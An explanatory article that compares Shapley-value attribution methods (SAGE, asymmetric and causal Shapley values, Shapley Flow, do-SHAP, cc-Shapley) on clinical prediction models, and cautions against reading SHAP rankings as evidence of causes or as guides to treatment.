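Shapley values can divide a model's performance among its predictors, instead of a single patient's prediction, as in Ma and Tourani's game. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) introduced SAGE, a widely used version. The value of a set of predictors is then the C-index that the model achieves when given only those predictors. Global importance in a SHAP bar chart measures how far a predictor moves the predictions, whether or not they become more accurate. A SAGE share measures how much the predictor adds to accuracy, and it can be negative if the predictor makes the predictions less accurate.

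SAGE keeps the trained model and fills in the unknown predictors as conditional SHAP does. In their simulation, the researchers also tried refitting a model for each set of predictors. The refitted models that left out stage were linear, so they missed the gene's curved effect through stage.

The team calculated ordinary shares, which they call symmetric, and asymmetric shares, which count only the orders that place genes before stage.

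| | Leaving out the genes | Symmetric shares | Asymmetric shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Genes | 0.023 | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Stage | – | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age, sex and tumour site | – | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| Total | – | 0.754 | 0.754 |

The model improved on chance by 0.254. Genes account for 9% of that improvement by the leave-one-out test, 51% by the symmetric shares and 68% by the asymmetric shares.

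Most of the difference comes from the orders in which predictors can be added. The table below treats the genes as one entry and age, sex and tumour site ("others") as another.

| Order of joining | What the model knows before the genes join | Counted in asymmetric shares |
|---|---|---|
| genes, stage, others | nothing | yes |
| genes, others, stage | nothing | yes |
| others, genes, stage | others | yes |
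| stage, genes, others | stage | no |
| stage, others, genes | stage and others | no |
| others, stage, genes | stage and others | no |

The leave-one-out test corresponds to the last two rows, where the genes join after everything else. Symmetric shares give those two orders a third of the weight, and asymmetric shares give them none. The step that makes genes look unimportant therefore never enters the asymmetric average. (The match is not exact, because the leave-one-out test refits the model and SAGE does not.)

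Ruling out the three orders in which stage comes before genes also changes the credit for age, sex and site, although the researchers made no assumption about whether these come before or after genes. Genes come before these three predictors in half of the six possible orders but in two of the three allowed ones, so genes get more of the credit for shared information. Of the 0.043 that the genes gained, 0.029 came from stage and 0.014 from the three predictors, mostly from age, whose credit fell from 0.021 to 0.010.

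The real calculation differed from the table only in treating the 500 expression values, the subtype and the predicted stage as three separate entries, whose shares the researchers added up afterwards. As with blood pressure recorded twice, splitting one source of information into several entries can increase its total share. In the extreme case where the three gene entries and the actual stage all carried the same information, symmetric shares would give genes three-quarters of the credit, while a single gene entry would get half. The genes' symmetric share of 0.130 may therefore be somewhat too high.

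The asymmetric gain went mainly to the two short summaries of gene expression, the subtype and the predicted stage. The subtype's share rose from 0.028 to 0.043 and the predicted stage's from 0.025 to 0.048, while the share of the 500 expression values barely changed (0.076 to 0.082). The researchers attribute this to blockForest, which restrains the long list of genes more strongly than the summaries. More than half of the genes' gain thus belongs to the predicted stage, a variable built to reproduce the tumour's stage. Crediting this variable to the genes makes sense if gene expression drives stage, but if expression merely reflects stage, the variable is a second, noisier record of it.

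The two other models showed the same shift from symmetric to asymmetric shares. For fusedTree, a small decision tree combined with regressions on the genes (C-index 0.747), the genes' share rose from 0.122 to 0.170 and that of stage fell from 0.121 to 0.071. For a ridge regression (C-index 0.711), the genes' share rose from 0.075 to 0.143 and that of stage fell from 0.118 to 0.058. The three models differed in whether genes or stage had the larger symmetric share. Genes had the larger asymmetric share in all three, but the assumed order favours that result.

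### Do the gene attributions follow the stage?

The researchers also calculated SHAP values for each test patient, on a logarithmic scale of accumulated risk, and compared the genes' values across stages. They reasoned that if stage did not mediate the effect of the genes, those values should be similar in every stage. With symmetric values, the differences between stages were small but statistically significant (p = 1.4 × 10⁻³). With asymmetric values, they were much clearer (p = 4.3 × 10⁻⁹). The two kinds of values differed most in stages III and IV.

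This shows that gene attributions are associated with stage, but it does not show mediation. The same pattern would appear if stage influenced gene expression, or if a third factor influenced both. The smaller p-value is also not independent support for the asymmetric method. When expression predicts stage, the asymmetric calculation adds that link to the genes' share, so a stronger relation between the share and stage is expected by design.

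The comparison also depends on few patients in stages I and IV, only about a dozen each in the test set if the split was proportional. Goedhart and colleagues themselves point out that per-patient values make it easy to run many such comparisons, which risks p-hacking (running tests until one turns out significant).

Another of their tests gives better evidence that genes carry information of their own. It checked whether the genes' attributions help predict relapse in the test patients once the attributions of all other predictors are known. They did, with p = 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for symmetric values and 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ for asymmetric ones. A version with fewer assumptions gave weaker results in the same direction (p = 4.4 × 10⁻³ and 5.6 × 10⁻⁴). These tests treat the trained model as fixed, so they don't account for how training on other patients might have changed it.

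### A small test set from merged studies

If events were spread evenly between the training and test sets, about 50 of the 169 test patients relapsed or died. By a standard approximation for the AUROC, a C-index based on so few events has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.08. The comparison between the models with and without genes is more precise because both were tested on the same patients, but another random split could plausibly halve or double the difference of 0.023.

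The choice of model mattered at least as much as the genes. Ridge regression with genes (0.71) did worse than blockForest without them (0.731). Without the genes, the AUROC for predicting relapse within five years fell from 0.789 to 0.737, more than twice the drop in the C-index.

All the patients came from one collection, *mcsurvdata*, which Caballe Mestres, Berenguer Llergo and Stephan-Otto Attolini (2026) assembled from four earlier studies. They adjusted the expression values of three studies to match the fourth, and included only microsatellite-stable tumours, which leaves out a minority of tumours with a particular fault in DNA repair. The test patients therefore resembled the training patients more closely than patients at a new hospital would, and expression values from a new laboratory might not match those of the fourth study as well.

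### Which comes first, expression or stage?

The asymmetric result depends on the assumption that gene expression drives stage, but the simulation also lets us calculate the gene's share if stage drives gene expression. The figures below are shares of the explained variation, which was 0.88 in total. Half of all orders put the gene before stage and half put it after, so the symmetric share is the average of the two one-way shares. The gene's symmetric share is 0.25 and its share with the gene first is 0.48, so its share with stage first is 2 × 0.25 − 0.48 = 0.02.

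| Assumed order | Gene | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gene before stage | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| No order | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Stage before gene | 0.02 | 0.74 |

The model and the data are the same in every row, but a reader would call the gene the main predictor if they accept the assumption and almost irrelevant if they reject it. Frye and colleagues allow either order, because even a user who knows the causal direction may prefer an explanation based on immediate causes to one based on root causes.

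In real tumours, it is uncertain whether gene expression affects stage or the reverse, because doctors measure expression after the tumour has reached its stage. Inherited DNA would clearly come first, but expression changes as a tumour grows. *Phenotypic plasticity and genetic control in colorectal cancer evolution* reports DNA and RNA sequencing from several places within the same tumours. Most of the variation in expression inside a tumour did not follow the genetic ancestry of its cells. This weakens the assumption that expression affects stage but does not refute it, because the prediction model uses differences between patients, not within tumours.

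*Advances in Colorectal Cancer Cell Biology and Clonal Evolution*, a review, reports that signals from the surrounding tissue can switch tumour cells back and forth between states. Gene expression may therefore be partly a response to where the tumour has grown. The review also notes that a patient's original tumour and its metastases share most of their mutations, which suggests that changes other than mutations help the cancer to progress. These could include changes in expression, so expression may also affect stage. Probably both effects exist, forming a loop that no ordering of the variables in an asymmetric calculation can represent.

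Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a related difficulty for predictors that are effects of the condition rather than causes. For example, diabetes raises blood glucose, and glucose raises HbA1c, a blood marker of long-term glucose levels. If HbA1c depended on diabetes only through the measured glucose, an asymmetric calculation would add glucose first and give HbA1c nothing. Smoking, by contrast, kept the credit for its effect through blood pressure, because that chain runs towards the outcome. Two equally informative predictors can therefore receive very different shares because of the direction of causation. Gene expression that reflects a tumour's spread would be closer to HbA1c than to smoking.

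The team that developed the method for the cancer data warns against interpreting its shares causally without further assumptions. A causal reading would require an assumption about whether expression affects stage or stage affects expression, and also that no unrecorded factor influences both expression and relapse. Patients in stage III usually receive chemotherapy after surgery and many in stage II do not, so the relation between stage and relapse already includes the effect of treatment, which was not among the predictors. The researchers chose asymmetric shares over causal Shapley values partly because causal Shapley values would have required them to specify why genes and stage are correlated with age, sex and tumour site.

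### Which measure suits which decision

Goedhart and colleagues conclude that "there is no general best way to quantify feature importance". Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, recommend the leave-one-out measure for deciding whether to collect an additional measurement, and a predictor's performance by itself for judging whether it could replace others that are unavailable. They consider Shapley shares suitable when several correlated predictors measure the same underlying thing.

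By this standard, the leave-one-out figure of 0.023 is useful to a hospital that already knows every patient's stage and is considering a gene test, because it estimates how much the test would improve the hospital's predictions. It misleads when a reader takes it to mean that gene activity has little to do with relapse.

Verdinelli and Wasserman add that a loss of accuracy is easy to interpret, whereas a Shapley share averages over many smaller models, most of which nobody would use. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, object that Shapley shares can also credit a predictor that has no role in the outcome, as with the leg arteries in Ma and Tourani's example. They argue that a predictor should score zero whenever it adds no information to the rest. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen do not regard such credit as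 a mistake, because the predictor does carry information when the one it stands in for is missing.

Doctors can face that situation with colorectal cancer. Before surgery, they may have a biopsy that a laboratory can use to measure gene expression, but they have only a provisional stage from scans, because pathologists determine the final stage from the removed tumour. The value of a gene test at that point depends on how well expression predicts relapse without the final stage, and the leave-one-out figure of 0.023 would probably understate that value.

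## Age and blood pressure in a mortality model: adding a causal graph to SHAP

Age clearly comes before blood pressure, whereas researchers can argue about whether gene expression or tumour stage comes first. In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021) drew a causal graph that included an arrow from age to blood pressure, and used it to compare ways of dividing up a prediction of survival. Their data came from NHANES I, the health survey that Liu and Ungar also used, and covered 9,932 people and 18 predictors: age, sex, race, a poverty index, BMI, three blood-pressure measures and ten blood tests.

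The XGBoost model predicts the logarithm of the death rate, so a share of 0.10 raises the predicted rate by about 11% (e^0.10 ≈ 1.11). Wang and colleagues mostly compared each person with one randomly chosen participant instead of the population average, which makes the numbers easier to trace.

### Three shares for one person's age

The person in their main example was 40 years old, and the reference person was 35.

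| Predictor | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Asymmetric Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.10 | −0.26 | 0.16 |
| Blood pressure (three measures) | −0.09 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| Blood protein (two measures) | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Serum magnesium | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Everything else | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Total | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

(The totals differ slightly only because of rounding.) Being 40 instead of 35 raises the predicted death rate by 11% according to marginal SHAP and by 17% according to asymmetric Shapley values. According to conditional SHAP it lowers the rate by 23%, as if being older protected people.

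The marginal share of 0.10 covers only the model's direct use of age. In the causal graph, age also raises blood pressure, and the model predicts earlier death when blood pressure is higher. Asymmetric Shapley values add age before blood pressure, so age's share rises to 0.16 because it also includes the effect on the prediction of the blood pressure increase expected over five years.

Blood pressure's share falls by about the same amount, from −0.09 to −0.14. This person's readings already lowered the predicted risk compared with the reference person's, although this person was older. Once age is known, the readings are credited with a larger reduction, because the calculation now compares them with what is normal at 40.

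The conditional share of −0.26 arises differently, as Wang and colleagues explain using serum magnesium. The person had a magnesium level of 1.19, and survey participants with that level were on average older than 40. When magnesium enters the calculation before age, the expected prediction is therefore that for an older person. Adding the person's actual age of 40 then lowers the prediction, so age receives a negative share. Magnesium receives 0.20 instead of 0.02 because its share now includes the information it carries about age.

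The −0.26 means that the patient is young for someone with these blood results. It does not mean that age protected the patient, since older participants in the survey died sooner. The choice of reference also explains part of the difference from the marginal share. A 40-year-old is older than the 35-year-old reference person but well below the average age of 50 in a sample of 100 participants, so many other measurements would also suggest a higher age. For a 42-year-old compared with the same reference person, the marginal, conditional and asymmetric shares of age were 0.23, −0.38 and 0.30. Wang and colleagues name six further measurements that contributed to that reversal, including serum iron and cholesterol.

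The reversal doesn't depend on an unusual reference person. Another example compares a 51-year-old woman with the sample of 100. Her age was almost exactly average. Marginal SHAP gave it −0.07 and the asymmetric method gave it −0.08, but conditional SHAP gave it +0.23. Her systolic blood pressure was 118, against an average of 135. People with such a reading tend to be younger than 51, so learning her age raised the expected risk.

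### Credit for arrows instead of variables

Asymmetric Shapley values capture age's effect through blood pressure, but they can hide the effects of variables further downstream. In the table, all the credit for blood protein went to a general "blood protein" variable that Wang and colleagues had added to the graph as a common cause of the two protein measurements. Serum protein itself received 0, although changing it would change the prediction.

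Their own method, Shapley Flow, gives credit to the arrows of the causal graph. The graph includes the model's output as its last variable, with an arrow from each predictor the model uses. Each predictor also has an arrow from a separate "other causes" variable, which stands for everything the graph leaves out.

Every arrow initially carries the reference person's values. The method then switches the arrows one at a time to the patient's values, recalculates the variable each arrow points to, and follows the change through the graph to the output. It credits every arrow on that route with the resulting change in the prediction. These credits can depend on the order in which the arrows are switched, so the method averages them over the possible orders.

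In the smoking example, the model is f = 0.2 × a + x, where a is smoking and x is blood pressure. One more unit of smoking raises blood pressure by 0.6. The patient has a = 1 and x = 1, and the reference person has 0 for both.

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Smoking → model's output | 0.2 |
| Smoking → blood pressure | 0.6 |
| Other causes → blood pressure | 0.4 |
| Blood pressure → model's output | 1.0 |

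The credit on the two arrows into blood pressure (0.6 from smoking and 0.4 from other causes) adds up to the credit on the arrow out of it (1.0). The two arrows into the output have credits of 0.2 from smoking and 1.0 from blood pressure, which are the marginal SHAP values. The asymmetric Shapley values are the total credit on the arrows out of smoking (0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8) and the credit on the arrow out of the other causes (0.4). The diagram therefore shows both the direct effect of smoking (0.2) and its total effect (0.8).

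In Shapley Flow, the values on the arrows crossing any line drawn between the starting variables and the output add up to 1.2. But the same 0.6 can appear on two successive arrows, so the method doesn't have to split it between smoking and blood pressure. The arrows out of each variable add up to its total effect, which is 0.8 for smoking and 1.0 for blood pressure.

Wang and colleagues also found a case in which a cause had a low share because its effects nearly cancelled. In census data on income, marginal, conditional and asymmetric Shapley values all gave one person's age a share close to zero. Shapley Flow showed that age raised the prediction along some arrows and lowered it along others by almost as much. A bar chart of the shares would have looked nearly the same if age had not affected the prediction.

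### A test in which the graph was given

To check the numbers, Wang and colleagues replaced XGBoost with linear models and assumed that the predictors also influence each other linearly. The correct answers then follow from the equations. The direct effect is the predictor's coefficient times the change in the predictor. Their "indirect effect" is the whole change in the output when someone sets the predictor to its new value, which corresponds to a total effect. They averaged the absolute errors over 1,000 test cases and all the variables in the graph.

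| Method | Survey data: direct | Survey data: indirect | Simulated graph: direct | Simulated graph: indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Marginal SHAP has no error on direct effects, as expected from the smoking example. Asymmetric values still have an indirect error of 0.6 because they are exact only for variables at the start of the graph, and variables further along lose credit to those before them.

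Shapley Flow's perfect score shows that the method computes what it is meant to. It is not evidence about the causes of death in the survey, because Wang and colleagues calculated the reference answers from the same graph they gave the method. If the graph had been wrong, both the method's answers and the reference answers would have been wrong in the same way, and the error would still have been zero.

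The paper describes the survey graph as an oversimplification, meant only as an illustration. The graph starts with age, race and sex, which influence the poverty index, and all four influence the health measurements. The paper's description of the graph includes no arrow from BMI to blood pressure, although obesity raises blood pressure. If that arrow is missing, the harm obesity does through blood pressure counts towards blood pressure's other causes.

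For the 42-year-old, marginal SHAP gave race −0.06 and the asymmetric method gave it −0.24, because the graph has arrows from race to blood pressure, magnesium and blood protein. Wang and colleagues caution that the real relation between race and these measurements is far more complex. A doctor can't tell from an arrow how much of that relation reflects income, diet or medical care that the survey did not record.

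The method also assumes that the "other causes" of different variables are unrelated. Smoking, for example, raises the white blood cell count and shortens life, but it is not among the 18 predictors. In the smoking example, suppose that stress makes people smoke more and also raises their blood pressure, and that only 0.2 of the 0.6 association is due to smoking itself. A graph without stress would still put 0.6 on the arrow from smoking to blood pressure. All the totals would add up, and you could not tell from the diagram that quitting lowers the score by only a third of the amount shown for that path.

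### Learning the graph from the data

*Causal SHAP* presents a two-step method meant to avoid the need for an expert's graph. The first step uses the Peter–Clark (PC) algorithm to look for a graph that fits the data. The algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables, then deletes the line between any two that are unrelated or become unrelated once certain other variables are held fixed.

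The algorithm then uses colliders to work out which way the arrows point. Suppose diet and sleep are each related to BMI and are unrelated to each other in the population, but are related among people with the same BMI. This happens if diet and sleep both influence BMI, but not if BMI influences either of them, so the algorithm can draw both arrows into BMI.

The causal discovery algorithm cannot determine which way the arrows point in a simple chain, such as the one from smoking through blood pressure to disease, because the data would look the same if all the arrows were reversed. It therefore leaves the directions open, and Causal SHAP averages the effects over the graphs that remain possible.

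In the second step, the method estimates the total effect W of each predictor on the outcome by multiplying the effects along each path and adding up the paths. Each predictor's weight is its share of these effects:

γ(i) = |W(i)| / (|W(1)| + … + |W(M)|)

The method multiplies a causal Shapley value by this weight and then rescales the results so they again add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. A predictor with no path to the outcome gets zero.

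This weighting can reduce the credit given to an upstream cause, even if the graph is entirely correct. In the first smoking example, where the model was f = x, the causal Shapley values were 0.3 for smoking and 0.7 for blood pressure. The total effects are 0.6 and 1, so the weights are 0.375 and 0.625. Multiplying the Shapley values by these weights and rescaling lowers smoking's credit to 0.20 and raises blood pressure's to 0.80.

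The paper tests the method on simulated heart-risk data, with these equations:

BMI = 0.4 × diet score + 0.5 × sleep duration + noise

heart risk = 1.5 × BMI + noise

mental health = 1.5 × BMI + noise

One more point of diet score therefore raises heart risk by 0.6, and one more hour of sleep by 0.75. (The numbers are invented, and sleep may not have this effect in reality.) Diet and sleep act only through BMI, as smoking acted only through blood pressure. Mental health has no effect on heart risk. The benchmark values come from applying the remedy of leaving out the intermediate variable and refitting the model with only the upstream predictors.

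| Method | Diet score | Sleep duration |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.55 | 3.64 |
| Causal SHAP | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| Shapley Flow | 2.40 | 3.93 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.31 | 1.19 |
| Marginal SHAP, first program | −0.55 | 0.11 |
| Marginal SHAP, second program | −0.19 | 0.32 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Causal SHAP came closest overall, with a root-mean-square error of 1.0 over the two predictors, compared with 1.3 for Shapley Flow and 1.8 to 2.6 for the others. It also gave mental health exactly zero. But it credited diet with only 43% of the benchmark value and sleep with 62%, and Shapley Flow was much closer for sleep. The comparison leaves out BMI, the variable that competes with diet and sleep for credit.

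The results for the competing methods are also hard to reconcile with each other. Wang and colleagues showed that Shapley Flow and asymmetric Shapley values agree for variables at the start of a graph. Sleep is at the start of this graph, but the two methods give it 3.93 and 0.04 in the table. Some of the differences must therefore come from how the researchers ran each method, such as the reference they used.

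A second simulation included a proxy, coffee drinking. Smoking and stress raised both coffee drinking and the risk of lung cancer, but coffee had no effect on cancer. Marginal SHAP gave coffee a value of 1.8 or 1.95, depending on the program, conditional SHAP gave it 1.98, and causal SHAP gave it zero. The PC algorithm recovered the correct graph in both simulations, but both met its assumption that there are no hidden causes, and both contained colliders that made the directions of the arrows detectable.

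The paper also used two real data sets, on irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer, where nobody knows the correct graph. It ranked the predictors by each method, then added them to a model in that order and measured how well the model performed. For irritable bowel syndrome, the AUROC was 0.859 for Causal SHAP, 0.859 for conditional SHAP and 0.855 for the better of the two marginal programs. For colorectal cancer, it was 0.627 for Causal SHAP and 0.626 for the same marginal program. These differences are too small to matter, because the results varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between runs.

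Even a clearly better result would not have shown that the ranking was causal, because the test measures how well variables predict, and coffee would have scored well on it. The irritable bowel data also had 31 variables and only 294 patients for training. From these, the algorithm had to decide which of the 465 possible pairs of variables to connect, and any mistake in the graph carries over into the weights.

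### Simulating interventions with one causal model

The do-SHAP method takes the causal approach a step further by replacing the model's output with the outcome itself. Its value function is

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

where Y is the outcome, such as the disease. Causal Shapley values have the model's prediction f(X) in that position. The difference matters for a predictor that is a consequence of the disease. A diagnostic model may rely heavily on it, so causal Shapley values give it credit, but changing it would not change the disease, so do-SHAP gives it zero.

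The drawback is that the usual approach needs a separate formula and separately trained models for every subset of predictors. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, instead train a single causal model with one equation for every variable in the graph. To estimate the result of an intervention, they fix the chosen variables in that model and simulate the rest.

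They also save time by skipping calculations that cannot change the result. If smoking acts only through blood pressure, fixing both gives the same expected outcome as fixing blood pressure alone. This equality is why smoking lost credit, and it lets the program compute the outcome only once.

In 30 simulated data sets, the estimates were close to the correct values when the causal model fitted the data well, and a simple linear version was less accurate. Marginal SHAP differed clearly from the correct values. Unlike Causal SHAP, the method can account for some hidden common causes if the graph shows where they are and the effects can still be estimated from the recorded variables.

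As in the test of Shapley Flow, the researchers supplied the correct graph. Parafita and colleagues say that their techniques are "sensitive to graph misspecification". They add that some other causal methods still give a valid estimate if one of their two fitted parts is wrong, but that theirs lacks this safeguard. When the graph is unknown, they advise starting with an algorithm such as the one in Causal SHAP and refining the result with expert knowledge or randomised experiments.

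The do-SHAP shares also explain an average. They add up to the difference between the expected outcome for people with this patient's characteristics and the expected outcome for everyone. If these are 30% and 10%, the shares explain the difference of 20 percentage points, but they don't explain why this patient fell ill and others with the same characteristics did not.

### Problems that a correct graph does not solve

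Researchers who propose a causal version of SHAP usually begin by listing the faults of earlier causal versions. Some of these faults remain even if everyone agrees on the causal graph.

Urbaniak and colleagues found that causal Shapley values can give credit to a variable that is a consequence of the outcome being predicted. In their example, X causes M, M causes Y, and one model predicts X from M and Y, much as a diagnostic model predicts a disease from its consequences. Conditional SHAP gave M a share of 0.219 and Y a share of 0.139, although neither affects X. Causal Shapley values correctly reduced Y's share to zero but raised M's to 0.357, because the total is fixed and M received all the credit that Y lost.

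A second objection concerns setting an intermediate variable to the patient's value. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, use an example in which X1 is between 0 and 1, X2 is X1 plus a random amount between 0 and 1, and the output is the larger of the two. With a reference of zero for both variables, causal Shapley values assign 0.75 to X1 and 1.25 to X2 for someone with X1 = 1 and X2 = 2. But X2 can only reach 2 if X1 is 1, so part of X2's credit belongs to X1. Their method, DAG-SHAP, gives credit to arrows, as Shapley Flow does, but makes the variables' shares add up to the prediction. It assigns 1.5 to X1 and 0.5 to X2.

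Asymmetric Shapley values would give the same 1.5 and 0.5 here. Sun and colleagues reject them because, when smoking and high blood pressure together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, always putting smoking first gives all the extra risk to blood pressure. They also fault Shapley Flow because its scores for variables don't add up to the prediction. In the smoking example, the scores were 0.8 and 1.0, which sum to 1.8 rather than 1.2. This is a fault only if the reader wants shares of one prediction rather than the effect of each variable.

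Martin and Haufe looked at collider bias that arises inside the SHAP calculation, even without any selection of patients. In their example, a doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise glucose:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes affects 15% of patients, and the average breakfast has 60 units of carbohydrate. A patient with a glucose of 135 who ate an average breakfast has about a two in three chance of diabetes. If the patient ate 100 units instead, the chance is below 1%, because the breakfast explains the high reading. Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look protective. In a similar simulation with blood glucose, average blood sugar and BMI as predictors, a high BMI appeared to protect people from diabetes.

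cc-Shapley observes the predictor whose share it is calculating but sets the other known predictors by intervention. Setting glucose by intervention would cut its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets zero credit, while glucose keeps its credit as a sign of the disease. Causal Shapley values such as do-SHAP would give both zero, since neither glucose nor one breakfast causes diabetes, and that explanation would be useless for a diagnostic test. cc-Shapley also requires the correct graph and assumes there are no hidden common causes.

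### The last arrow leads to the model

Of these methods, do-SHAP can be applied to the outcome, and cc-Shapley measures how informative a predictor is about that outcome. The others explain the output of a prediction model, even when they use a causal graph. In Shapley Flow's graph of the survey data, the arrow from age to blood pressure represents a biological effect, while the arrow from blood pressure to the output represents how XGBoost uses blood pressure to make its prediction.

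A correct graph of the predictors doesn't make that last arrow causal. In the kidney simulation, the model used insulin prescriptions because the hospital had not recorded diabetes. Even if a researcher drew every arrow among the four recorded predictors correctly, insulin would still receive credit, because the model uses it. Similarly, low magnesium in the survey could be a sign of an unrecorded illness. If so, a supplement would change the model's prediction but not how long the person lives.

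The shares that SHAP assigns to predictors can be read as effects on the patient only if the model captures those effects. To do so, the model must include the common causes of its predictors and the outcome, leave out consequences of the outcome, and fit the relation between the predictors and the outcome well. Developers who aim only for accurate predictions have no reason to check the first two conditions.

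Even then, a predictor's share of the predicted risk is not the same as the benefit of intervening on it. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts heart attacks from BMI and sleep. On average, each extra unit of BMI raises the risk by 1 percentage point, and each lost hour of sleep raises it by 2. If these effects added up, someone with a BMI 5 units higher and 2 fewer hours of sleep than a reference person would have 9 points more risk. Because the two effects reinforce each other, the model predicts 11 points more than for the reference person. An attribution method has to divide these 11 points between the two predictors, and Sun and colleagues give the example of 6.5 for BMI and 4.5 for sleep.

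Suppose the extra BMI would raise this person's risk by 5 points if they slept as much as the reference person. Sleeping two more hours would then lower the risk from 11 points above the reference to 5, a benefit of 6 points, not 4.5. If lost sleep alone adds 4 points, losing the extra weight without sleeping more would lower the risk by 7. These benefits add up to 13 points because each includes the 2 points that arise only when both risk factors are present, so they cannot both be shares of the 11 points.

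## From a SHAP ranking to an intervention: how to read the charts in clinical use

Some clinical tools already use SHAP values to choose advice for individual patients. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping*, describe a prototype for people who may be in the earliest stages of dementia. Its neural network receives brain scans, walking tests, cognitive tests, and measurements of proteins in blood and spinal fluid. It then estimates the probability that a person belongs to each of four classes:

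- normal cognition
- subjective cognitive decline, in which people notice their memory or thinking getting worse but still score normally on tests
- motoric cognitive risk syndrome, in which people have such complaints and also walk slowly
- progression to mild cognitive impairment or dementia

The researchers used data on 226 members of BIOCARD, a long-running US study of people who were cognitively normal when they joined. Seventy of them later developed mild cognitive impairment or dementia. The network was 93.7% accurate, and gait speed had the highest global importance.

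| Predictor | Average absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Gait speed | 0.214 |
| Volume of the hippocampus, a brain region needed for memory | 0.187 |
| p-tau181 in spinal fluid, a protein that rises in Alzheimer's disease | 0.162 |
| Executive function score | 0.139 |
| Amyloid-β42 in spinal fluid | 0.108 |
| Time to stand up, walk a short distance and sit down again | 0.094 |
| Volume of the amygdala | 0.071 |
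| Years of education | 0.053 |

For each patient, the tool uses the four probabilities and the five predictors with the largest absolute SHAP values to look up advice in a table of rules. If the probability of the motoric syndrome is above 0.6 and gait speed is among the five predictors, it recommends aerobic exercise, resistance exercise, and practice doing two tasks at once. If no class reaches a probability of 0.5, it recommends annual monitoring. A doctor can override the advice.

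The researchers state that the ranking is not causal. A high SHAP value for gait speed means it helps the model tell risk levels apart, and they caution against inferring that faster walking would lower anyone's risk. They justify the advice instead by noting that gait speed is modifiable and that existing guidelines recommend ways to improve it. Yet in their conclusion they call gait speed, hippocampal volume and tau "the most significant risk factors".

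### From slow walking to exercise

Advising slow walkers to exercise to prevent dementia assumes that exercise lowers their risk. Slow walking may be an early sign of changes in the brain, in which case training could make people walk faster without affecting the disease. Or exercise might protect the brain in ways unrelated to gait, and then people who walk at a normal speed would benefit too. The SHAP ranking would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether exercise would help.

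Gait speed would also rank high whatever its relation to dementia, because slow walking is part of the definition the researchers used to label participants with the motoric syndrome. A model that recognises the syndrome therefore has to rely on gait speed.

The exercise advice therefore has to rest on the evidence behind the rules. Wang and colleagues cite a Chinese expert consensus, World Health Organization guidelines, and studies in which combined physical and cognitive training improved physical and cognitive function in people with the syndrome. This is a reasonable basis for recommending exercise to everyone in that class, but it doesn't show that people with gait speed among their top five predictors benefit more than the others, as it would need to do to justify the SHAP step. The rules also ignore the sign of a SHAP value, so gait speed can reach the top five for someone whose unusually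 fast walking lowers the estimate.

The tool's recommendations matched clinicians' decisions in 86.3% of cases. This shows that the advice resembles current practice, but not that it helps patients. A prospective study with 120 participants is due to finish in 2027. The evidence on accuracy is also hard to judge, because the sample consists of 156 participants who stayed cognitively normal and 70 who progressed, and the researchers don't report how many belonged to the two classes in between.

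These rules would tend to miss an upstream cause. The researchers name vascular disease and a sedentary life among the factors that contribute to both syndromes, but they don't list blood pressure or physical activity among the model's inputs. Suppose a developer added blood pressure, and that high blood pressure harms the brain mainly by shrinking the hippocampus and slowing the gait. Both of those are already inputs, so blood pressure would receive little credit and seldom reach a patient's top five. A tool that acts only on the top five would then usually leave it out, even for patients whose blood pressure was treatable.

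In the existing table of rules, control of vascular risk factors appears only in the advice for the motoric syndrome, so a person with subjective cognitive decline and untreated hypertension would get recommendations on cognitive training, diet, sleep and stress, but not on controlling blood pressure.

### Risk with and without a treatment

A patient deciding whether to have a treatment needs estimates of the risk with it and the risk without it. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) call these potential risks, and show how easily doctors can mistake the output of an ordinary prediction model for one of them.

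The first example is PREDICT, a model that estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. One of its predictors is whether the person takes medication to lower blood pressure. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes the medication and has a systolic pressure of 120, the estimate is 15%. Changing only the entry for medication to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%.

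She should not conclude that stopping the tablets would lower her risk. The medication probably stands in for an earlier diagnosis of hypertension, which the model doesn't include, much as insulin stood in for diabetes in the kidney simulation. The second estimate also assumes that her pressure would stay at 120 without the tablets, but it may be 120 because of them and would probably rise if she stopped. A SHAP chart of this model would show the medication raising her predicted risk.

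Leaving the treatment out of the model doesn't solve the problem. In a model of deaths from pneumonia, patients with asthma had a low predicted risk, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. A doctor who sent them home because of that estimate would have removed the care that kept their risk low. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, was developed without accounting for people in its data who started statins during follow-up, so a low estimate may partly reflect that treatment.

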